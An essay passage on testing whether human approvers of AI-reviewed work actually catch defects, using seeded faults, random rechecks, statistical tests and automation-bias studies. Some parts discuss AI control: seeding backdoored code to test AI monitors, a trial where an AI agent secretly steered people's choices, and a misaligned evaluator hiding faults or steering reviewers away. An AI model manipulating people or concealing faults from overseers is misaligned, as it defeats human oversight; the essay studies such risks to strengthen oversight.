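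*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a fuller record for AI developers. For a random sample of AI-generated work, a company would note whether a person reviewed it, how much AI helped with the review, which defects the work had, how severe they were, and when they were found (during review, between review and production, or afterwards). This would show what share of the known defects human review had caught. The record can't include defects that nobody has found yet, so the most recent work will look better than it is.

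### Planting defects

A team can avoid much of this guesswork by planting known faults, called seeded defects, in the work and counting how many the approver finds.

Airports have tested baggage screeners for years with threat image projection. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the image of a passenger's bag, and the system records whether the screener notices it. *Covert Testing*, from the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA), says officers can see one of these images at any time of day and that the collection contains tens of thousands. The Department for Transport's *Threat image projection library software* lists the set approved for use on British equipment.

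*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) explains that projected threat images make threats less rare, give screeners feedback that real bags almost never provide, and measure performance. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum hit rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

At the airport in this study, screeners detected 88% of the projected threats. The researchers had 51 of the airport's screeners rate how realistic 600 of the projected images were. By their ratings, 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some threats seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe, and others lay at an odd angle in a neatly packed bag. Screeners also mentioned guns lying on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide one. At least one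 such fault appeared in 65% of the images of loose items in a tray, compared with 8% of the images of bags and suitcases.

If screeners learn to spot fake-looking images, the hit rate will overstate how well they detect real weapons. Riz à Porta and colleagues still think the system serves its purpose, since about two thirds of the images looked realistic. Their view seems fair for training, but I would be more careful about treating 88% as the chance of catching a real gun.

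Airports also show that a test is of little use if nobody collects and checks the results. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that some American airports had failed to report their results over fiscal years 2009 to 2014, and that the TSA did not systematically analyse the data for national trends. In another TSA programme, people posing as passengers tried to get forbidden items past officers. An independent contractor ran its own tests, and the results indicated that the TSA's figures had probably overstated how well officers did.

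### Choosing faults for code review

The team could test the colleague who approves refund changes by adding a fault to a sound change and putting the change in the colleague's normal queue. A safeguard the colleague doesn't control would have to stop the change from reaching customers, and the team should tell the colleague about the fault soon after the decision.

The test's result depends on which faults the team seeds. In the earlier example, the approver catches 70% of the defects in unscreened work but only 40% of those that get past the evaluator, which are mostly subtle. Seeding the same mix of faults found in unscreened work would therefore make the human check look almost twice as good as it is. To prevent this, the team can run each seeded change through the evaluator first and use only the ones it passes.

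People also tend to plant faults that are easy to plant. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) put 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were deletions of information, not inserted mistakes. Nobody knows how closely the 100 errors resemble those in real papers, but the result suggests that a test of approvers should include omissions, such as deleting the line in the refund code that blocks a second click.

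A planted fault might also not be a real fault. *Tampered ML* (2026) describes a check for this in a project that adds realistic flaws to the designs of published machine-learning experiments. Reviewers see the original and altered designs side by side, without knowing which is which, and choose the sounder one. They then learn what the flaw was and judge whether it was valid, ambiguous or invalid. If experienced developers can't agree that a seeded change is worse than the original, approving it shouldn't count as a failure.

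A team can detect a complete breakdown with 30 well-chosen faults. If an approver catches none of them, the team can be 95% confident that the approver's true catch rate is below about 10%, because someone who catches 9.5% of such faults on average has only a 5% chance of missing all 30. An approver who catches 12 of 30 might have a true rate anywhere from about 23% to 59%, so a team needs around 100 faults per person to reliably tell someone who catches 40% from someone who catches 60%.

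The test can also raise the detection rate it is meant to measure. If each of the six approvers gets one seeded fault a day, it takes six weeks to give each of them 30. During those weeks, an approver sees a defect about once in 54 items instead of once in 87. People miss fewer targets when targets are more common, so approvers may do better during the test than before or after it. They may also suspect that they are being tested. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that such tests plausibly overstate real detection because of this suspicion.

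### Seeded faults at AI companies

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research want governments to get results of this kind from the leading AI companies. They propose reporting the share of seeded flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, that get past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. Besides airports, they cite clinical laboratories as a precedent, since these have to test samples whose correct results are withheld from them alongside samples from real patients.

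A combined figure could hide a useless human check, though. In the example, the evaluator catches 80 of 100 seeded defects. An approver who catches 40% of the remaining 20 raises the total to 88, and one who signs everything leaves it at 80. Both totals look respectable, and a slightly better evaluator could reach 88 without any help from the approver. Because the proposal focuses on the human reviewers, the company would have to publish their result separately.

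According to Pistillo and colleagues, nobody has run such a test, or at least published one, on the people who work behind the companies' AI monitors. Anthropic has acknowledged that it didn't extensively evaluate its human review step, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for human reviewers as future work. Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands in Claude Code was also a seeded test, but it used hired testers working on somebody else's code. Apollo Research tests AI monitors for both companies, so it has a professional interest in more testing. But the gap it describes is easy to verify, and the companies could close it by publishing results.

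The same paper suggests planting flawed proposals among the big decisions that companies reserve for people, such as whether to deploy a model. It cites a trial in which, 86% of the time, people chose the option that their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. Interpreting that figure requires knowing how often people would have chosen the same option without the agent. A planted proposal needs no such comparison if its flaw is serious enough that any competent person who noticed it would reject the proposal. However, companies make few of these big decisions, so collecting 30 results could take years.

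The ICO mentions a related idea, "mystery shopping", in which an organisation deliberately supplies misleading information to check that human input is meaningful. It lists this as an option to consider but doesn't expect organisations to do it.

### Checking a random sample again

Seeded tests cover only the faults that somebody thought to plant. To learn about real faults, the team can ask other people to recheck a random sample of the approved items. These reviewers shouldn't see the AI evaluator's result or the approver's decision.

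Real defects are rare, so testing for them takes a large sample. If the approver adds nothing, 1.16% of approved items are defective. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, a second reader would have to recheck about 260 approved items, spread over several weeks, and find no defects. At ten minutes each, that is 43 hours of work. This sample size assumes that the second reader catches every defect. If they catch 70%, the sample has to be about 370 items.

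Even then, the attentive approver leaves 0.36% of approved items defective, so a sample of 260 has about a 60% chance of containing at least one defect. The team would need a much larger sample to show that this approver does better than one who signs everything. Thirty seeded faults would immediately distinguish the two, so it makes sense to use seeded faults to judge the approver and random samples to find the kinds of fault people forgot to plant.

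The team should also recheck all the rejected items. There are only 24, and without a second opinion the team can't tell the attentive approver's rejections from random ones.

### Hiding the evaluator's result

An approver who scores low on these tests may lack the skill to find defects, or may have been reassured because the evaluator flagged nothing. To find out which, the team can hide the evaluator's result for some randomly chosen items and compare how often, with and without that result, the approver catches defects the evaluator missed.

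The group of items reviewed with the evaluator's verdict hidden has to include some that the evaluator flagged. If approvers know that they receive only passed items, they can infer the verdict even without the green tick. The evaluator's flags can still take effect after the approver has decided, so that no faulty change goes live because of the experiment.

This leaves the hidden group with a defect rate of 5% and the normal group with 1.16%. If the approver catches more of the defects the AI missed in the hidden group, that could be because defects are more common there. The team could avoid this problem by preparing special batches with the same defect rate for both conditions and telling the approver that rate. It would also need seeded faults, because hiding the AI's result for a tenth of the 1,000 items yields only about one naturally missed defect a day.

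The average difference can also hide opposite effects, as it did in the trial where 50 mammogram readers used a detection program. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed that trial by type of reader and type of cancer. They called a decision "aided" if a reader recalled a cancer only with the program's help, and "hindered" if the reader recalled it only without the program. The effect of the program is then:

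change in sensitivity = P(aided) − P(hindered)

The researchers estimated the program's effect for readers of different ability and for cancers of different difficulty. Using readings done without the program, they measured a reader's ability as the share of cancers the reader recalled minus the share of healthy women recalled, and a cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it.

For the 44 less able readers, the program raised sensitivity on the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8). For the six most able readers, it lowered sensitivity on the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 points (3.4 to 25.7). The program correctly marked 37 of the 45 easier cancers but only 4 of the 15 harder ones. It may therefore have harmed the best readers' performance most, and on the cancers where their reading was needed because the program missed most of them.

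I wouldn't put much weight on the 14.5 points. The researchers chose the dividing lines after looking at the data, and the best group had only six people. The result could also partly be regression to the mean. People who score highest in one test usually do a bit worse in the next, even if nothing else changes, and these six fell from 40% on the harder cancers to about 26%, close to the 29% that the other readers had scored alone. Povyakalo and colleagues reject this explanation because ability was not significantly related to sensitivity without the program, but the p value was 0.08, which doesn't rule out a relationship. Still, reporting aided and hindered decisions separately takes little effort, and a team that looks only at the average could keep a procedure that makes its best approver worse.

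### Shuffling the decisions

Some organisations already have records of decisions and outcomes and don't need to plant anything. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, developed a test for whether people's decisions contain information that an algorithm doesn't have. Its null hypothesis, the assumption that it tries to disprove, is:

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

Here Y is the true outcome, Ŷ is the person's decision and X is the information available to the algorithm. The formula means that once we know X, the person's decision adds no information about the outcome.

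The test works in four steps:

1. Find pairs of cases that are identical, or nearly so, in everything the algorithm can see.
2. For each pair, toss a coin to decide whether to swap the person's two decisions.
3. Count the errors in the shuffled data, and repeat the shuffling many times, for example 1,000.
4. Compare the results with the person's real errors. If hardly any shuffled version has as few, the person must have known something that isn't in X.

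Alur and colleagues applied this to 3,617 patients who came to emergency departments with bleeding in the stomach or gut. Doctors had to decide whether to hospitalise each one. A standard risk score, based on nine facts such as blood pressure and pulse, seemed to do better than they did. Hospitalising everyone with a score above 7 would have been right 79% of the time, compared with 55% for the doctors. (The doctors were cautious. They hospitalised 86% of patients, and only about 42% turned out to need it, but they missed just 1% of those, whereas the rule would have missed 27%.)

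The researchers then looked at 1,000 pairs of patients with identical values for all nine facts. In most pairs, swapping the doctors' decisions made no difference, because the doctors had treated both patients the same way or both patients had the same outcome. In the other 44, the doctors had made the better choice 42 times, which would almost never happen by chance (p < 0.001). They evidently knew something that the score left out, perhaps that a patient was taking blood thinners. With only 100 pairs, however, the doctors chose better in five and worse in one, which was not a significant result (p = 0.061).

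This is encouraging, because it shows that people can be less accurate than a machine overall and still add something to it. It's also close to what a team wants to know about its approvers. As Alur and colleagues note, X can be the algorithm's own output. All passed items have the same output, so any two of them make a pair, and the null hypothesis becomes I(Y; H | passed) = 0. The test then checks whether rejections fall on defective items more often than they would by chance. If somebody rejects 24 of the 865 items at random, the chance of catching seven or more of the ten defects is less than one in a billion. Catching even two or more would happen only about 3% of the time.

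The team can also add facts to X, such as who the developer is. If it pairs only items by the same developer, an approver who rejects newcomers' work without reading it will no longer appear to add information. But X can't include everything the evaluator sees, because no two pull requests contain the same code and the researchers say their method doesn't scale well to such detailed data.

There are limits to what the test can prove. It assumes that the decision doesn't change the outcome, which often isn't true. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025) adapts the test to college advisers, whose purpose is to change how students do. In that setting, if advisers' help is well aimed, their actions will be linked to students' later results, but such a link doesn't fully prove that the help is well aimed. If the test finds nothing, that doesn't mean the decision should be automated, because people may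 have other reasons for wanting a human to make it.

The biggest obstacle for approvers is that the test requires knowing the true outcome for every item. The hospitals could see when a patient they had sent home came back. But a rejected refund change never goes live, and an approved one may contain a fault that nobody notices for years.

### Why the evaluator's record looks too good

Missing outcomes also distort what the team believes about the evaluator. In medicine this is called verification bias. According to the Catalog of Bias, it can occur when only some people in a study have their diagnosis confirmed by the best available test. A biopsy is unpleasant and risky, so patients whose scan looks normal rarely have one, and the cancers the scan missed may never enter the statistics.

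In the example, developers examine every item that the evaluator flags, so all 40 defects it catches go into the record. The ten it misses are recorded only if the approver finds them. If the approver finds a share h of the missed defects, an evaluator with a true sensitivity of s will seem to have a sensitivity of:

apparent sensitivity = s / [s + (1 − s) × h]

The last column below uses the earlier cost model, with a loss of $2,000 per defect and an approver who would catch 70% of the missed defects if they read everything:

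| Missed defects that the approver finds | Evaluator's sensitivity according to the record | Apparent value of reading one passed item |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 40 of 47 (85%) | $11 |
| 1 | 40 of 41 (98%) | $1.60 |
| 0 | 40 of 40 (100%) | $0 |
| True figures | 40 of 50 (80%) | $16 |

The evaluator is the same in every row, but its record improves as the human check gets worse, as with GitHub's figures for Copilot.

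This can start a spiral. Suppose the colleague has a busy month, reads fewer changes and finds one missed defect instead of the usual seven. The team's dashboard now shows the evaluator catching 98% of defects, up from 85%. The manager concludes that the tool has improved and gives each approver more items. The colleague calculates from the same figure that reading a change is worth $1.60, far less than the $10 it costs, and stops reading them. The next report shows 100%. Everyone has responded sensibly to the numbers, but the defects that get past both the evaluator and the colleague have risen from three per 1,000 items to ten.

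The damage can spread to later versions of the evaluator if the company trains them on past decisions, because an approval is a convenient way to label a training example as sound rather than defective. The attentive approver gives this label to three defective items, while an approver who signs everything gives it to all ten, which are the examples the evaluator could have learned most from. If five of those ten conflict with unwritten requirements, the new version is trained on five more examples that treat such conflicts as acceptable. The random approver does a different kind of harm by labelling about 24 sound items as defective.

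Wrong labels also distort the comparison between an old evaluator and a new one. Suppose the new version catches every defect the old one caught, plus eight of the ten it missed. Measured against the records of an approver who signs everything, both versions appear to have a sensitivity of 100%, and the new one appears to raise eight extra false alarms. The team could well keep the old one.

AI companies that monitor their own agents face a similar risk. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of agents' work a week, about one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of those. Such reviews can show how many flags were false alarms, but however many people take part, they can't show what the monitors missed, because that is in the unflagged transcripts.

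Medical statisticians correct for this with a method that Begg and Greenes developed. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* describes how it uses the results from patients who had the definitive test to estimate the results for those who didn't. For the evaluator, the team would draw a random 200 of the 865 passed items before the approver removes any, recheck them, and scale up the number of defects found. Two defects in the sample would suggest about nine among all the passed items and a sensitivity of 82%. Three would suggest 13 and a sensitivity of 76%. The estimate is rough, but both figures are much closer to the true 80% than the 100% on the dashboard.

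The correction works only if the choice of items to recheck depends on nothing except the evaluator's result. If the approver picks 200 changes that look suspicious, the sample might contain six defects. Scaling up from that sample would give an estimate of 26 missed defects and a sensitivity of 61%, and the team would blame the evaluator for faults that don't exist.

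## Which remedies restore an independent judgement

A team that finds its human check adds nothing has to work out why. The approver may be reassured when the evaluator flags nothing, may not know what the evaluator can't see, may have no reason to make an effort, or may not have time to read. A remedy for one problem won't necessarily help with the others. Paying a bonus to someone with 50 seconds per item, for example, doesn't give them time to trace a double refund.

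Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that names four conditions for useful oversight by clinicians: they must know the system, have time to assess its output, have the authority to challenge it, and be able to intervene in practice. These are reasonable minimum conditions, but they don't guarantee an independent judgement. The mammogram readers in the earlier experiments were free to disagree with the program but still missed more cancers when it had marked nothing.

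### Judging before seeing the AI's result

If people are reassured when the machine flags nothing, the obvious remedy is to have them decide before they see its results. Psychologists class this as cognitive forcing, which interrupts habit by adding a step at the moment of decision that makes people think. Checklists and enforced pauses are other examples.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an experiment with 199 people online. Participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI offered suggestions, a quarter of them wrong. Some people saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to answer first and could then change their answer, or had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The three forcing steps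 worked about equally well, so the table combines them:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Suggestion with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

With the forcing steps, people followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions, but they still did much worse on those questions than people who had no AI. Their overall score hardly changed even though they got more answers right when the AI was wrong, so they must have got slightly fewer right when it was correct (roughly 67% instead of 72%, judging from the averages).

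That trade would be worse for an approver, whose evaluator is wrong about one passed item in 87 rather than one suggestion in four. Suppose a forcing step helped the approver catch 19 percentage points more of the ten defects the evaluator missed, but also made them reject an extra 5% of the 855 sound items. At the costs used earlier, catching two more defects would save about $3,800, while the 43 needless rejections would cost about $4,300. Figures from a food quiz won't carry over to code, but a team that tries a forcing step should count needless rejections as well as extra catches.

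Approvers may also resent the extra step. In the quiz, people gave the worst ratings to the versions that best kept them from following wrong suggestions.

Medical trials are less encouraging. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) cites a 2014 trial in which cognitive forcing failed to reduce diagnostic errors among medical students. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers reduced the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, then zero, and the physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. One group formed its own view before seeing the AI's answer, but this didn't improve performance. In the final block, that group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first.

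This result is strange because the AI was wrong every time in the final block, and people who had already made up their minds should have been harder to mislead. But the researchers had also deliberately mismatched the sounds and visual cues in that block, which might have led physicians to make a wrong first judgement and keep it. With so few physicians, some of the 13-point gap could also be due to chance. Neely adds that 38% of them were still in training and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. The trial is therefore better evidence that judging first is an unreliable remedy than that it does harm.

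Visual search research offers some evidence for delaying the AI's output. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (Kunar and Watson, 2023) cites an experiment by Kunar in which people missed fewer cancers when the program's marks appeared after they had examined the mammogram than when the marks appeared with it.

Judging first is harder to arrange for an approver who receives only passed items, because they know the evaluator's result before opening the file. To judge independently, they would need to receive all 1,000 items unsorted. At ten minutes each, the extra 135 would take about 22 hours a day to read, which the six approvers don't have. But a team could give them an unsorted sample of the work. In the chemical-checking experiment, people who couldn't see the first checker's results didn't reduce their effort.

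Hiding the evaluator's result also has a limited benefit. An approver who reads with full attention, unaffected by the absence of flags, still catches only four of the ten defects the evaluator misses, because most of them are subtle. The experiments on missing flags suggested that false reassurance might reduce that to two or three, so hiding the result could at best recover one or two defects per 1,000 items. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* makes the same point about doctors, arguing that a second reader improves safety only if the two readers don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

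### Results that appear only on request

A less drastic option is to let people consult the machine about something they have already noticed. AuntMinnieEurope's *Using CAD 'on demand' may be more effective than prompts* describes a 2012 Dutch study led by Rianne Hupse, in which nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms twice. In one mode, the program outlined the regions it rated suspicious enough. In the other, it displayed nothing until the reader clicked on a spot. If it had found anything there, it then showed its mark and a suspiciousness score.

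Readers detected 67 of the 80 cancers with ordinary prompts and 73 with marks shown on request. Their score on a measure that accounts for false alarms improved from 0.57 without the program to 0.62 with marks on request. Ordinary prompts did not change that score.

The study doesn't show that hiding the marks caused the improvement, because only the on-request version gave readers a score. A reader who was already worried about a spot may have found the score useful for deciding what it was. Readers in the ordinary mode also recorded their findings before the prompts appeared, and judging first didn't make the prompts any more useful.

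When the program shows marks only on request, an unmarked area can't reassure a reader who hasn't looked at it yet. But the absence of a mark can still mislead a reader who asks. If the colleague suspects the line that pays out refunds, clicks on it and gets no result, they may drop a doubt they would otherwise have followed up. The reported results don't separate out the cancers that the program missed, so it's unclear how often this happened.

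For code review, the most useful thing to show on request might be the problems the evaluator detected but didn't report. If the double refund fell just below the threshold for a comment, the colleague could click on the refund line, see the evaluator's grade, and have a reason to look further. This wouldn't help with a fault the evaluator never detected.

### Telling approvers where the evaluator is weak

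Many organisations warn their staff that the AI makes mistakes. Kunar and Watson ran three experiments on such warnings, each with about 40 people whom they had trained to find growths in simulated mammograms. Of the images that contained a growth, 60% had a red box in the right place, 20% had one in the wrong place, and 20% had none.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the boxes greatly help people find cancers, and the other half read that the boxes could make them miss one. In the other two, the researchers told one group to use the boxes. They told the other group to ignore the boxes and warned: "Often the CAD cues are INCORRECT". The table compares the groups that got a warning with those that didn't:

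| Warning | Images with a growth | Misses when the box was in the wrong place | Misses when there was no box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Strong | 50% | Fewer | No clear difference |
| Strong | 10% | No clear difference | No clear difference |

The strong warning also reduced false alarms when a box highlighted healthy tissue. So it helped people doubt a wrong flag, but there is no sign that it helped them find what the program hadn't flagged, which is what approvers need to do. The one reduction in misses was modest (p = 0.04) and didn't recur when growths were rarer. Even then, growths appeared in one image in ten, which is still far more often than one item in 87.

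The experiments had about 20 people in each group, so they could have missed a small benefit. They also had no group without instructions, so part of the difference may come from telling people to rely on the boxes. If approvers followed an instruction to ignore the evaluator completely, there would be no point in showing them its results.

General warnings may fail because people already know the machine is fallible. In an experiment for Skitka's NASA report, 80 students did simulated flight tasks, some of them with an aid that announced events they had to respond to. The researchers told them the aid could miss events but that their other instruments were always accurate. The aid missed six events out of 100. Students with the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it overlooked 0.18. Yet the students with the aid underestimated its reliability, guessing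 that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%.

A specific notice gives approvers something to act on. A developer might learn that the AI reviewed the change before the last two edits, never ran the code, and had no access to the customer complaint behind it. Review tools could produce much of this automatically from their records of which files they opened and which version they read.

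Suppose the approvers know that the evaluator never catches conflicts with unwritten requirements, which account for five of the ten missed defects. If checking a change for these conflicts takes three minutes and finds 70% of them, the six approvers can check 720 items a day and catch about 2.9 defects. In the same hours, they could read 216 items in full and catch about one. The three minutes and the 70% are invented. Approvers who look only for unwritten requirements will also miss most other faults. The team has to keep the notice up to date, because an update could give the evaluator a new blind spot that approvers don't know to check for.

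### Accountability and pay

Some approvers know what to look for and have time to look, but have little reason to. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000) and found that people made fewer omission and commission errors when they were held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

Accountability had a less clear effect on professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and making them accountable had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance and their use of the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and made fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only afterwards, and the feeling may not have caused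 the checking, since conscientious pilots might do both. Making pilots accountable may have had no significant effect because they already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. If so, extra accountability would work better on people who had felt little of it.

An organisation therefore can't assume that putting someone's name on an approval will make them feel responsible for it, but it can choose what to hold approvers accountable for. If managers ask about the length of the queue every week and never ask about missed defects, approvers are accountable mainly for speed.

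Paying reviewers for accuracy may not help much either. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 people online to check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each person saw ten tables and marked the AI's figure as correct or incorrect. Half learned beforehand that the most accurate 10% would receive a bonus, but the offer made no meaningful difference to accuracy.

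The bonus was only £0.75 on top of £1.95, so for a typical participant with a one-in-ten chance of winning, it was worth less than 8 pence. An approver whose salary depended on how many defects they missed might react differently. But Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and were limited by the difficulty of the task. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions, and a reward can't give a checker that knowledge.

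The same experiment tested what happens when disagreement takes more work. Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they marked one as incorrect. They accepted more wrong figures than the other participants, as the earlier model of approvers' incentives would predict, but they also rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.

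Nearly all passed items are sound, so someone who approves everything is right 98.8% of the time. An approver's accuracy could therefore easily rise while the check becomes useless. For the colleague at the shop, accepting more wrong items would matter far more than raising fewer needless queries. This suggests making a query as easy as an approval, for example with a button that lets the approver ask the developer to explain a line without first proving it wrong.

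Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. People who were more sceptical of AI were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer wrong figures, though they also rejected more correct ones. Only 1,230 of the participants answered the questions about attitudes, and attitudes were not randomly assigned, so this doesn't show that making people more sceptical would improve their checking. A team could choose sceptical approvers, but with only one defect in 87 items, even a slightly greater tendency to reject sound work would send many sound items back. Choosing approvers by how many defects they catch and how many sound items they send back would work better.

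Beck and colleagues also varied whether the AI's first three answers were all correct or all wrong. This had no meaningful effect on how carefully people checked the other seven. Early errors alone evidently don't make people more careful, perhaps because people who don't notice the errors can't learn from them.

### Reading a sample properly

None of these remedies gives an approver more time. If a team can't hire more people or reduce the number of items, its approvers can read some items in full instead of glancing at all of them.

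Suppose they read 20% of the 865 passed items, chosen at random. That is 173 items, which take 1,730 minutes at ten minutes each and fit into the 2,160 minutes available. The sample contains two of the ten missed defects on average. If the approvers catch 70% of those, they find:

10 × 20% × 70% = 1.4 defects a day

Spending two minutes on each of the 865 items would take the same time, but reviewers would have to catch 14% of the missed defects to do as well, which is unlikely when most of them are subtle.

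A random sample still lets through more than eight defects a day, so the choice of items matters. Suppose 100 of the 865 items change payment code, and the approvers read all of those plus 73 others at random. The result depends on how many of the missed defects are in the payment code. The last column uses the 40% catch rate from the earlier example, in which mostly subtle defects were left:

| How the team chooses 173 items | Missed defects in the sample | Found at a 70% catch rate | Found at a 40% catch rate |
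|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | 2.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| All payment code, which contains 5 of the 10 | 5.5 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| All payment code, which contains 1 of the 10 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| All payment code, which contains none | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

A good guess about which items are risky more than doubles the number of defects found, and a mediocre guess does almost no harm. To find half of the ten missed defects at a 70% catch rate, the team would need a rule that picks out the fifth of the work containing more than 70% of them. Few teams know enough about their defects to do that, but they can give priority to the items where a defect would cost most. If defects in payment code cost ten times as much as others, reading all of that code may be worthwhile even if it contains only one defect.

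A better-targeted sample also makes defects less rare. When half of the missed defects are in the payment code, about one sampled item in 32 is defective, instead of one in 87, which should weaken the low-prevalence effect.

The random part of the sample is still necessary. It gives every item some chance of a full read, so a producer can't avoid scrutiny just by keeping faults out of payment code. It also tests the team's assumptions about risk. To estimate the total number of defects, the team has to allow for the different chances of selection. The approvers read all the payment code but only 73 of the other 765 items, so each defect they find outside the payment code stands for about ten. Over 20 working days, they might find 70 defects in payment code and seven elsewhere. Those seven represent about 73 defects, so the two groups contain about the same number.

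The evaluator shouldn't choose the whole sample. Its uncertainty helps find items close to its threshold, but can't reveal the kinds of fault it never detects. A misaligned evaluator could also steer people away from certain items to get them approved.

If approvers also sign the other 692 items, the records will show human approval for work that nobody has read. It would be more accurate to record those items as released on the evaluator's result alone.

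### Dropping the approval

Recording items this way means accepting that much of the work has no human approval. Some people argue for removing the person from most decisions. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports critics' view that if an AI consistently outperforms people at a task, a human reviewer adds noise instead of information.

The approver who rejects 24 passed items at random fits that description. Those rejections prevent about $560 of losses a day and cause about $2,400 of delay, so the shop would be better off without them.

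An approver who signs everything does no such damage. Abolishing the signatures would save little time, since 865 a day at ten seconds each take less than two and a half hours. The stronger reason to abolish them is that managers count them as a check, and may accept a weaker evaluator or give it riskier work because they believe a person will catch what it misses.

Anthropic replaced a weak human check with a classifier in Claude Code's auto mode. In its experiment, the testers blocked hardly any of the dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Permission prompts are also more of a burden than a quick signature at the end because they keep interrupting the user. A team could drop these prompts and still require approval of plans, which users reject much more often.

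A team needs evidence that a check catches nothing before removing it, such as an approver missing all 30 of 30 seeded defects. Overload alone isn't enough evidence, because people who read even a quarter of the items still catch some defects. Some organisations also aren't free to remove a check. According to BMJ Future Health (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before implementation.

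The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises a compromise proposed by a scholar named Price. Price wants developers and medical organisations to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, partly because clinicians are overstretched. Once a product is in use, experts would spot-check it or audit random samples. People would then check whether the system still works instead of approving each result. This would suit an AI evaluator whose faults are frequent enough to show up in a sample and whose individual mistakes aren't disastrous.

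Removing a careful reader is riskier when the evaluator may conceal faults, because a test that uses only ordinary defects will then underestimate what the team loses. The team also loses most of its evidence about what the evaluator misses.

The heart-sound trial gives a rough idea of when physician review helps and when it hurts. Physicians using an AI that was right 90% of the time were right about 81% of the time, so they would have done better by always following it. When the AI was always wrong, they were still right about 58% of the time, whereas following it would have made them wrong every time. If those were the only two states, removing the physicians would improve average accuracy as long as the AI was in its failed state for less than about 13% of cases. An organisation that can't independently detect such failures can't know whether its AI is below that threshold.

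Only 12.5% of the physicians mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and only 37.5% did so when the researchers asked. Yet they must have disagreed with the AI in more than half of the final cases, since every correct answer was a disagreement. Neely reports that the researchers recommend that organisations monitor patterns across thousands of decisions. A log of disagreements could have revealed the failure even though most of the physicians never mentioned it, but only because they were still making their own decisions.
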